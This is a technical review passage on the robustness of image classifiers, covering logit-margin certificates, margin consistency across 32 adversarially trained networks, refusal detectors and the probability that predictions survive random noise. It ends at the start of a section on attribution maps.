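With a logit margin of 3 and an L of 10, no ℓ2 change shorter than 3/(10√2), or about 0.21, can alter the label. Doubling the logits doubles both the margin and L, so the radius is still 0.21. Hein and Andriushchenko published guarantees of this kind in 2017, and Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama formalised the link between margin and radius in 2018.

A network may be much steeper in some regions than near a given image, so a limit on steepness near the image can give a larger radius. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) proves a version for correctly labelled images that uses only the steepness of the gaps within a distance r. Suppose the logit margin is 3 and no gap changes faster than 5 per unit of distance within 0.4 of the image. Dividing 3 by 5 gives a radius of 0.6, but the guarantee stops at 0.4 because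 the gap might fall faster beyond that.

Ngnawé and colleagues cite proofs that computing L exactly is NP-hard for deep networks and that no efficient algorithm computes even the local version. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change gives an easy upper limit on L. If each of ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of 3, the limit is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a logit margin of 3 then guarantees a radius of only 0.00004. The true L is usually much lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Estimates from sampled slopes, such as CLEVER, can be too low, which makes the radius too large.

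*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews six approaches to estimating L, including sampling and integer programming. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the numerical limits for standard trained networks are too loose to guarantee anything useful. The attention layers of transformers may have no finite L unless one restricts the inputs. Some researchers instead design networks whose L is 1 by construction, but these networks label fewer images correctly.

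### Refusing inputs with a small logit margin

Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to decide which inputs a system should refuse to label. Suppose an attacker has changed an image x by at most ε, which switched its label from A to B. Before the change, A led B by at least m(x), and afterwards B leads A by at least the altered image's own logit margin. The gap between A and B has therefore moved by at least the sum of the two margins, and it can't have moved by more than √2·L·ε. So the altered image's logit margin is at most

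√2 · L · ε − m(x)

The defender has only the altered image, so they don't know m(x), but m(x) can't be negative. Refusing every input with a logit margin of √2·L·ε or less therefore stops every successful attack within the budget. With an L of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the cutoff is about 0.71.

A drawback is that the system also refuses unaltered images whose logit margins are small. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design fixes L at 1. At a budget of 0.5, the rule refused 58.5% of unaltered images, compared with 86% for a rule based on SortNet's own certified radii. Both rules refuse inputs whose certified radius is below ε, so the lower refusal rate presumably comes from a smaller constant in the formula.

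For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the incoming image z, within the budget ε, and ends at a nearby image z′. It measures how far the predicted class leads the others at z and at z′, divides the drop in the lead by √2·ε to get the estimate L′, and refuses the input if the two leads add up to no more than √2·L′·ε. Since √2·L′·ε is just the drop in the lead, the condition becomes

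lead(z) + lead(z′) ≤ lead(z) − lead(z′)

This holds exactly when the lead at z′ is zero or negative, meaning that after the attack another class scores at least as high as the original one. In practice, the detector rejects an input if a short attack can change its label.

The refused images are therefore fragile, although Zhang and colleagues count every refusal of an unaltered image as a false alarm. Comparing the two rules on SortNet also shows how loose the guaranteed radius is.

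| ℓ2 budget | Unaltered images refused by the guaranteed rule | Unaltered images refused by the short attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 35.3% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 59.0% |

The rules nearly agree at a budget of 0.1, but at 1.0 the guaranteed rule rejects an extra 36% of the images, which the attack could not flip. A stronger attack might flip some of these, and the rest are stable but the formula can't prove it.

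On VGG16, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the detector refused every altered image in the main tests. It also refused 15% of unaltered images at a budget of 0.05 and 93% at 0.5. Adversarial training reduced the 93% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the detector will refuse a successful attack on such networks, and it held for 63% to 83% of the attacks on VGG16. Checking the condition requires the original image, so a system in use can't determine whether the guarantee covers a new input.

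They also designed an attack against the detector, which searched for altered images with the largest possible logit margin for the wrong class. These attempts both changed the label and got past the detector at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10.

### When the order of the margins is enough

A developer who only wants to find the most fragile predictions doesn't need exact distances. It is enough that the logit margins put images in the same order as the input margins do. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images x₁ and x₂,

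Δ(x₁) ≤ Δ(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

where Δ is the input margin. Doubling all the logits leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect margin consistency.

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this property is exactly what a developer needs to separate fragile predictions from stable ones with a cutoff. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every budget ε some cutoff λ separates the two groups perfectly. In any finite collection of images, λ can be the logit margin of the fragile image with the largest input margin. Every other fragile image is at least as close to the boundary, so its logit margin is at most λ, while every stable image is further away and so has a logit margin above λ.

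The converse also holds. Suppose one image has an input margin of 6/255 and a logit margin of 2, while another has an input margin of 3/255 and a logit margin of 4. At a budget of 4/255, only the second is fragile. To flag it, the cutoff must be at least 4, but that also flags the first image, which is stable. Any pair in the wrong order causes this failure at some budget, so a network for which a perfect cutoff always exists can't contain such a pair. (Images at exactly equal distances from the boundary are a harmless exception.)

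A network's last layer gives some reason to expect the two orders to agree. Earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. The exact formula for linear classifiers therefore gives the distance to the boundary in feature space. If the norm of the weight difference is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is roughly proportional to that distance. Ngnawé and colleagues found that dividing the margin by the actual norms hardly changed their results.

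Relating distance in features to distance in pixels is harder. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two distances rank images in the same order when the earlier layers multiply all distances towards the boundary by about the same factor. Consistent with this, they found that images further from the boundary in pixels also tended to have features further from those of their nearest adversarial example.

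A low Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure margin consistency. If the gap between any two logits changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, images at distances of 1 and 2 from the decision boundary have logit margins of at most 10 and 20. The actual margins could still be 8 and 3, in which case the image farther from the boundary has the smaller margin.

### The test on 32 networks

No real network is perfectly margin-consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 adversarially trained networks come, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran the FAB search without a size limit and used the size of the change it found as the input margin. To check these margins, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary with the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.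 On average, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They used three main measures:

- **Kendall's τ** compares the two orders over all pairs of images. It is the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.77 means that about 88% of pairs agree.
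- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.
- **The false-alarm rate at 95% detection** is the share of stable images that fall below the cutoff when the cutoff is just high enough to flag 95% of the fragile ones.

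For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks, one by Xu and colleagues and the other by Ding and colleagues. A CIFAR-100 network by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli was the best at detecting fragile predictions. The table compares these three networks with the WideResNet-28-10 by Rebuffi and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
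|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (CIFAR-100) | 28.9% | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 60.7% | 0.77 | 97.3% | 13.9% |
| Xu and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 63.9% | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Ding and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 41.4% | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |

The network by Xu and colleagues is more robust than the one by Rebuffi and colleagues, but its logit margins are much less reliable for identifying fragile predictions. Across all 32 networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found no dependence of τ on robust accuracy.

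For the network by Rebuffi and colleagues, suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 predictions are fragile, which is about the most that its robust accuracy allows. A cutoff that detects 95% of these flags 3,800, along with about 830 of the 6,000 stable predictions. Of the roughly 5,370 predictions it doesn't flag, 200 are fragile, or just under 4%. That is a good result for a single subtraction. A developer could use it to decide which images to test with a full attack or attempt a proof for, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for any given image above the cutoff is stable.

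The cutoff differs greatly between networks. For 95% detection on CIFAR-10, it was 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another. A logit margin of 5 would clear the first cutoff but not the second, so a developer has to set the cutoff separately for each network by attacking a sample of images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only a few hundred images to choose a cutoff, then estimated robust accuracy as the share of all test images that were correctly labelled and had a margin above the cutoff. With 300 images, the estimate's average error on CIFAR-10 was below two percentage points for most networks.

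The results also held in other settings. On five ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images and a budget of 4/255, τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, and false alarms at 95% detection ranged from 25% to 36%. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 changes, τ ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, and the best network had an AUROC of 99.0% with 5.5% false alarms.

### A learned substitute for the logit margin

Xu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used training methods that aim to increase the input margin directly. Such methods may move the boundary in pixel space without changing the logits to match. Two networks are too few to establish this, and an ℓ2 network by Ding and colleagues reached a τ of 0.66.

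For the two weak networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict an image's distance to the boundary from its features. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had measured with FAB, keeping 1,000 of them for validation. They call the prediction a pseudo-margin.

| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
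| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

These networks' features therefore contain information about distance that is missing from the gap between the top two logits. Even so, the pseudo-margin flags half of the stable predictions made by Ding and colleagues' network, which is too many for most uses.

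### Where the evidence stops

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only networks built to withstand small changes. At 8/255, practically every prediction of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is fragile, so a cutoff would have almost no robust predictions to separate from the fragile ones. The experiments don't show whether an ordinary network's logit margins predict its much smaller input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training might weaken margin consistency, because it pulls the features of all images in a class towards the same point and could erase the differences in their distance to the boundary.

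The distances are upper bounds, since FAB may miss a closer boundary. Random errors would make the measured τ too low. But if FAB fails more often on images with large logit margins, it would overestimate their distances and make τ too high. The close match with AutoAttack makes a large error at 8/255 unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about other distances.

An attacker could also try to create an image close to the boundary with a large logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues checked the adversarial examples produced by FAB, and for each of the 31 networks they list, at least 99% had logit margins below the cutoff. That was a very easy test, because FAB looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and the top two logits are almost equal there. Ngnawé and colleagues left to future work both images designed to produce a misleading score and images from sources unlike the training data.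 The attack that Zhang and colleagues aimed at their own detector shows what a test with such deliberately misleading images could look like, but its result doesn't apply to a simple cutoff on the logit margin.

### Using the gap during training

Even if a small logit margin often marks a fragile prediction, training the network to increase the margin may not make the prediction more robust, because the network can do so just by scaling up its logits. Khazem therefore combines two penalties. One applies when the true class leads its strongest rival by less than 1, and it grows with the square of the shortfall. The other applies when blurring the image or adding noise changes the class probabilities.

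On CIFAR-100, Khazem reports that the average lead of the true class rose from 2.31 to 3.64, while the norm of the logit vector rose only from 12.4 to 13.1, so larger logits explain little of the gain. Khazem's estimate of the logits' sensitivity to noise fell from 4.87 to 3.52. The ratio of lead to sensitivity, on which the guaranteed radius depends, rose from 0.47 to 1.03.

Khazem gives exactly the same average leads, 2.31 and 3.64, for two networks of different designs, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so these figures need some caution. The ratio also doesn't give a radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change, because the sensitivity is an average over random noise and a guarantee would require the steepest slope in any direction.

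In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on predictions that are correct but fragile. They also measure the lead of the true class over its strongest rival. A small positive lead means that the label is right but a wrong class scores almost as high. Because typical leads vary between models and tasks, they set the cutoff for each model so that a quarter of altered validation examples fall below it.

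The method then records how much probability the network gives to each wrong class for images of each true class, with examples below the cutoff counting most. Training penalises patterns in this record, such as several classes losing probability to the same wrong one. Most of the experiments test language models on multiple-choice questions, but one set uses images and CLIP, a model that labels a picture by matching it to written descriptions. The table gives results for attacks of up to 1/255, with the penalty applied both when creating the altered images and when updating the model. The risk score is the probability that the worst class loses to wrong classes, with the same weighting.

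| Image collection | Risk score without and with FragileFlow | Accuracy under attack without and with FragileFlow |
|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 28.3 → 26.9 | 22.7% → 22.3% |
| OxfordPets | 63.5 → 61.5 | 20.3% → 20.8% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 47.3 → 45.2 | 64.6% → 64.8% |

The risk score fell slightly in all three cases, but accuracy under attack changed very little, by less than it varied between training runs. On these images, reducing the measured leakage did not noticeably reduce the number of labels an attack could change.

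Researchers have also used logit margins in medical imaging. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) classified 143 microscope slides of lung tumours into subtypes that affect treatment. Blur, tissue folds and differences in staining can push a slide towards the decision boundary. The team used the logit margin to identify brittle cases and gave slides with small margins more weight in training.

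Their best network's accuracy rose from 91.7% to 95.9%, or by about six slides out of 143, with two further changes to the training loss. Their comparison of training losses doesn't isolate the effect of the extra weight on small margins. On slides from another collection, the highest accuracy among their networks was 80.1%.

Sabouri Rad and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as the alignment between the network's features and its logits. Some agreement is to be expected, because the last layer computes the logits directly from the features. The values look similar to those that Ngnawé and colleagues found, but they don't establish that a slide with a small logit margin would get a different label after a small change to the image.

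## The chance that a prediction survives random changes

Blur, tissue folds and uneven staining happen by accident and are not chosen to do the most harm. To test whether such accidents would change a slide's predicted label, a developer can randomly alter the image many times and count how often the label stays the same. This share estimates the prediction's average-case robustness.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define it for a classifier and an image x as

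p(x) = Pr[ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x)], with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution

Han and colleagues mostly use Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random amount with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. They use the probability that a prediction stays the same under noise to describe the original classifier, while randomized smoothing uses the same kind of probability to certify a smoothed classifier. The probability doesn't depend on the true label, so a wrong prediction can score 100%.

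Han and colleagues give the example of two images that both have an adversarial example nearby. Near the first image, 99% of points keep the label, but near the second only 1% do. A worst-case test fails both predictions, although far fewer disturbances would overturn the first.

Scher and Trügler, who proposed the test for rejected insurance applicants, argue that the random changes should match the errors likely in the application, and that these can differ from one input to the next. They therefore give each input x its own error distribution pₓ. The chance that the label changes is

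P = ∫ L(x, δ) pₓ(δ) dδ

where L is 1 if δ changes the label and 0 if it doesn't. They call 1 − P the real-world robustness of the prediction. A temperature sensor, for instance, may have different errors in hot and cold conditions, and a percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100.

In Scher and Trügler's most realistic test, a small network predicted fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather records included ten alternative estimates for each time, which they used to calculate how uncertain the variables were at that time and how the errors were correlated. Many predictions had a real-world robustness of nearly 1, and none fell below 0.5. Scher and Trügler did not test images, but camera errors also vary with the picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, mention noise that increases in dark regions and motion blur that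 depends on how fast an object moves.

### What an average over a test set leaves out

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had earlier measured how often slight everyday changes to an image alter a network's label. To build their ImageNet-P benchmark, they turned each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change such as noise, blur, snow, brightness and rotation. A network's flip probability is the share of pairs of compared frames that it labels differently, averaged over all the sequences.

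For noise, each frame is compared with the original image, but for most other changes it is compared with the previous frame. If the label switches once near the start of a 31-frame sequence and never switches back, the second method counts one flip in 30 comparisons, even though nearly every frame's label differs from the original's.

The flip rate is the ratio of a network's flip probability to that of AlexNet, an older network, on the same sequences, so it is not itself a probability. If a network's prediction flips 4% of the time and AlexNet's flips 8% of the time, the network's flip rate is 50%.

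Neither figure describes a single image. An average flip probability of 10% could mean that every image flips in a tenth of its comparisons, or that a tenth of the images flip every time. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, suggests that real networks are closer to the second case. The researchers added uniform noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel value of CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary ResNet-18 had labelled correctly. The labels flipped 2.36% of the time on average, but about 90% of the images flipped at most 1% of the time. The remaining tenth must have flipped at least 14% of the time on average.

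In *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, Schweimer and Scher (2022) also object that corruption benchmarks give no probability for a single input. They calculate this probability exactly for decision trees. A tree's rules divide the space of inputs into boxes, each with one label, so Schweimer and Scher add up the probabilities that a random error lands in each box with the original label. The number of boxes multiplies with every input feature, and neural networks have no explicit list of boxes, so researchers have to estimate the probability for photographs.

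### Why noise so rarely crosses the boundary

AutoAttack changed every correct prediction of that same ordinary ResNet-18, while random noise left nearly 98% of them unchanged. A flat boundary can explain most of this difference. Suppose an image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from such a boundary, and every pixel value receives Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.25. Only the component of the noise towards the boundary can change the label. That component is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.25, however many pixels the image has. To change the label, it has to exceed 0.5, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time.

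In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√d = 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, which is 28 times the distance to the boundary. Almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary needs to move it only slightly more than 0.5 to change the label.

For a two-class linear classifier, the general formula is

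p(x) = Φ(input margin / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.25, the chance of a flip falls very quickly as the distance grows.

| Distance to the boundary | Chance that noise flips the label |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.13% |
| 1.00 | 0.003% |

Moving the image from 1.0 to 2.0 would make an attacker's task twice as hard but would make almost no difference to a user who worries only about noise.

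### When the image nearer the boundary is safer

With a single flat boundary, images farther from the boundary are always more likely to keep their label under noise. Boundaries of other shapes can reverse this order. Suppose the wrong region near a second image is a thin slab that begins at a distance of 0.40 and ends at 0.45, with the original label again on the far side. This image has a smaller input margin than the first, 0.40 instead of 0.50, so an attacker needs a smaller change to flip it. Noise with a σ of 0.25 flips it only when the noise's component towards the slab is between 0.40 and 0.45, which happens 1.9% of the time. The second image is therefore slightly more likely than the first to survive noise, despite its smaller margin.

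Scher and Trügler describe two more cases in which the distance to the nearest change of label is misleading. One is a corner, where the label holds only while two measurements both stay above their thresholds. An input 0.5 above each threshold is still 0.5 from the nearest change of label, but noise can now push either measurement below its threshold, so the same noise flips the label 4.5% of the time instead of 2.3%. The other is noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. If the standard deviation towards a flat boundary is 0.1 instead of 0.25, a distance of 0.5 is five standard deviations, and the label flips about three times in ten million.

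They checked this on two standard tabular datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar signals. Ranking the test inputs by distance to the nearest change of label gave a partly different order from ranking them by real-world robustness, and how well the two rankings agreed depended on the size of the assumed errors.

### Counting flips

The simplest way to estimate the probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which means classifying many randomly generated noisy copies of the image and counting how many keep the label. Han and colleagues found that the estimate settled after about 10,000 copies per image for small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With that many copies, an estimated flip probability of 2.3% has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, which is barely precise enough to tell the image near the flat boundary from the one near the slab.

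Scher and Trügler also drew 10,000 samples per input, and got almost identical results when they repeated the procedure 20 times. Han and colleagues point out that the error in the estimated probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, whatever the number of dimensions. Sampling therefore works for photographs too, although realistic errors in thousands of pixels are harder to describe. Scher and Trügler expect the method to fail for inputs with many dimensions because nobody can explore the whole region around such a point, but estimating a probability doesn't require exploring all of it.

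Sampling often misses very rare flips. If noise changes a label once in a million times, a sample of 10,000 noisy copies will contain no flip 99% of the time. *SCARCE* (2026) studies such flips on MNIST and needs a million noisy copies of each digit to get reference values.

A method called multilevel splitting can estimate the probability of rare flips with fewer copies. It keeps the noisy copies in which the predicted class has the smallest lead, say the lowest tenth, and generates new copies whose leads are no larger than the largest among those kept. It then keeps the lowest tenth of the new copies and repeats this until the lead disappears. If that takes six rounds that each keep a tenth, the estimated probability of a flip is one in a million. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys 15 papers on estimation, the earliest of which, by Webb and colleagues, introduced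 this approach to neural networks.

### Replacing the network with straight lines

Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by treating the network as linear near the image. For each rival class k, they take the predicted class's lead over it, gₖ, and calculate how many standard deviations of noise it would take to close that lead:

zₖ = gₖ(x) / (σ · ‖∇gₖ(x)‖₂)

Here ∇gₖ is the gradient of the lead. With one rival, the chance of survival is Φ(z₁). With several rivals, one can't just add the chances of crossing each boundary, because the same noise may cross two at once. If two boundaries are each two standard deviations away, noise crosses at least one of them 4.5% of the time when they are at right angles, as in the corner example, but only 2.3% of the time when they coincide.

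The multivariate normal distribution takes care of this overlap. For K classes, the chance of survival is

p(x) = Pr[N₁ ≤ z₁, N₂ ≤ z₂, …, N_(K−1) ≤ z_(K−1)]

where each N is a random number from the standard bell curve, and the correlation between any two of them is the cosine of the angle between the corresponding gradients. This probability has no simple closed form, so software estimates it by sampling. For CIFAR-10, however, the samples have nine dimensions instead of 3,072, and the network doesn't have to classify them.

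The formula is exact for linear classifiers. For other networks, Han and colleagues offer two versions. Their Taylor estimator uses the leads and gradients at the image itself. Their MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages them over noisy copies of the image, of which five are usually enough, and so describes the network better at the distances the noise reaches.

Estimates based on straight lines can still be wrong. If the lead falls steadily until the thin slab at 0.40, the Taylor estimator treats everything beyond 0.40 as misclassified and predicts flips 5.5% of the time instead of 1.9%. Han and colleagues prove a limit on this estimator's error that grows with the noise and with the curvature of the boundary. The limit on the MMSE estimator's error also grows with the noise, but it depends on how unevenly the boundary curves in different directions rather than how sharply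 it curves overall. In their tests, both estimators came closest to the sampled values when σ was small, and they stayed accurate at larger σ on networks whose training penalised steep gradients.

The time needed for 50 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 was as follows.

| Estimator | Noisy copies per image | Ordinary processor, one copy at a time | Graphics processor, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
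| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min | 35 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 2 s |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | under 1 s |

The MMSE estimator is about 150 times as fast as plain sampling on a CPU, but only about 17 times as fast on a GPU. Plain sampling takes 0.7 seconds per image on a GPU, so anyone who has one and wants to check a single important prediction may as well count the flips directly.

### Noise survival and softmax

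The network already supplies a number between 0 and 1 with each prediction, the top softmax probability, and it is tempting to read this as the chance of surviving noise. The two are related. Han and colleagues replace the multivariate normal formula with a quicker approximation:

p(x) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−z₁) + exp(−z₂) + …)

The top softmax probability has the same form, with the raw leads gₖ in place of the zₖ. It therefore doesn't account for the amount of noise or the steepness of the network. On an ordinary ResNet-18, the softmax probability was not strongly correlated with the chance of surviving noise. The correlation was stronger, but still mild, on networks trained to be less sensitive.

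Han and colleagues also trained a second, much smaller network to tell images with high noise survival from images with low noise survival. They took the 25 highest and 25 lowest images from each CIFAR-10 class, 500 in all, and trained the network on 90% of them. It sorted 92% of the remaining images correctly. When they chose the 500 images by softmax probability instead, an identical network sorted 58% correctly. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images for each score, the figures were 74% for noise survival and 55% for softmax probability.

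The test supports a narrower claim than Han and colleagues' conclusion that their measure identifies robust and vulnerable images better than softmax does. Each small network had to recover the score used to sort its own images, so neither had to predict actual flips. The 92% result means that images with high and low noise survival look different. Those with high survival tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from the background, while those with low survival often had an object and background of similar, neutral colours. Images with high and low softmax probabilities have no such obvious difference. The CIFAR-10 figures also rest on only about 50 test images each, so 58% could easily be chance. The weak correlation is better evidence that softmax is a poor guide to noise survival.

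### The result depends on the noise

An average-case figure means little unless the distribution of the random changes is known, and in practice developers seldom know it. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the least favourable noise within a budget by adjusting a mixture of several Gaussian distributions to change as many correct predictions as possible. The mixture may depend on the image and its true label. In theory, the share of correct predictions that survives this noise is at most the share that survives any fixed noise from the same family, and at least the share that survives every allowed change. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the shares that survived were as follows.

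| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Fitted noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| VGG16 | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% | 0.00% |

ResNet-18's predictions survive uniform noise more often than ResNet-50's but survive the fitted noise much less often, so the choice of noise distribution can change which network looks more robust.

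The survival rates measured with fitted noise are probably still too high. Noise that can depend on both the image and the label should do at least as much damage as noise that can depend on neither. But for the ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured 76.27% survival when the noise could depend on both and 73.25% when it could depend on neither. When it depended on the label alone, survival was 64.88%, so the fitting evidently missed the worst distribution. As with searches for the input margin, a weak search makes the network look more robust than it is. Noise fitted to each image and its true label also has little in common with camera sensor noise.

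Everyday changes to an image can cause more errors than pixel noise. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on PathMNIST, a collection of bowel tissue images in nine classes. Their ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its average chance of giving the right label was 77% under random changes in colour saturation, 66% when the image was out of focus and 40% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 had higher accuracy but did about the same under motion blur (41%) and saturation changes (77%). The paper doesn't give the strength of the changes, so the percentages are hard to compare. They still suggest that a laboratory should test a slide with the faults its own scanner produces.

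### Accidents and attackers

An attacker who can choose the change will pick one that alters the prediction, so surviving 97.7% of random changes gives no protection if the budget is large enough to reach the boundary. An attacker who can add only random noise may still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 90%.

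Camera sensor noise is random, not chosen to cause errors. For a developer concerned only with such noise, a worst-case test can reject a prediction because of a change that would practically never occur. Many applications can tolerate a small risk below an agreed limit, which depends on how often the system makes a prediction. At 30 frames a second, with independent noise in each frame, a 2.3% chance of a flip produces a wrong label about every 1.5 seconds.

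*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problems, a classifier can survive all but a tiny share of random changes with almost no loss of accuracy and no more training data than ordinary learning needs, whereas surviving every change can require far more data and reduce accuracy. The proofs do not show that classifying photographs is one of these problems.

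In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared training methods designed for worst-case changes with methods designed for random changes. Correct predictions survived noise better after adversarial training than after training on random noise. Adversarial training also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 46%, while training on random noise left it near zero. They suggest that there may be little practical need for methods designed only for random changes.

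Their noise figures count only images that the network labels correctly before noise is added, because they do not consider a consistently wrong answer robust. Adversarially trained networks label fewer clean images correctly, so fewer are counted. Multiplying a network's survival rate by its accuracy on clean images gives the approximate share of all noisy images that it labels correctly. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

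| Training | Accuracy | Correct predictions that survive noise up to 0.03 / 0.12 | All noisy images labelled correctly at 0.03 / 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% / 47.07% | 92.6% / 44.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% / 85.32% | 92.8% / 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% / 94.85% | 83.5% / 79.5% |

A correct prediction is most likely to survive random noise if it comes from the adversarially trained network. But at a noise level of 0.03, about 8 steps out of 255, that network labels fewer noisy images correctly than even the ordinary network. At 0.12, it labels about as many correctly as the network trained on Gaussian noise. A developer who expects sensor noise but no attackers would do better with noise training.

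Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to connect the two approaches. They prove a lower bound on the chance of surviving noise, which they state in terms of the distance between two probability distributions. Written out, it amounts to

chance of a wrong label ≤ average loss over noisy copies / smallest loss at which the label is wrong

The usual training loss is −log of the probability the model gives the true label. When the model predicts a wrong label, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the loss averages 0.05 over the random noise, the noise therefore produces a wrong label at most about 7% of the time.

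To lower that average, they train on adversarial examples but give less weight to those with the highest loss, because random noise would rarely produce them. They report that this consistently made predictions more likely to survive random noise, and that the same weighting also helped when added to standard adversarial training.

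## Measuring whether the explanation of a prediction stays the same

A small change to an image can keep the label the same but change its explanation, meaning the pixels that appear to have produced the label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a doctor who uses a network to examine tissue images. The network labels an image malignant, and an explanation program highlights one part of the tissue, where the doctor might take a biopsy. If the program highlights a different part in an image that looks identical and gets the same label, the doctor has no good reason to trust either location.

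*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives a more general reason for wanting explanations to stay the same when the input changes slightly. People use an explanation of one prediction to understand how the model treats similar inputs, and an explanation that holds only for one exact image can't help them do that.

### Three ways to make an attribution map

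An attribution map φ(x) scores each pixel of the image x by its importance to the prediction. Dozens of methods produce such maps, and their results can conflict for the same prediction.

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, uses the slope of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel value. Ghorbani and colleagues take the size of each slope and divide by the total, so that the scores add up to 1:

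φⱼ(x) = |∂f_ŷ/∂xⱼ| / (|∂f_ŷ/∂x₁| + … + |∂f_ŷ/∂xₙ|)

A gradient map gives a pixel a high value if a slight change to that pixel would change the class score a lot. The gradient maps of ordinary networks usually look like coloured static.

Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a set of coarse grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's values, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a smooth blob over the important region.

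LIME needs only the network's outputs. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random selections of patches and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which patches were visible, and uses each patch's weight in that model as the measure of its importance.

### Ratios and distances between maps

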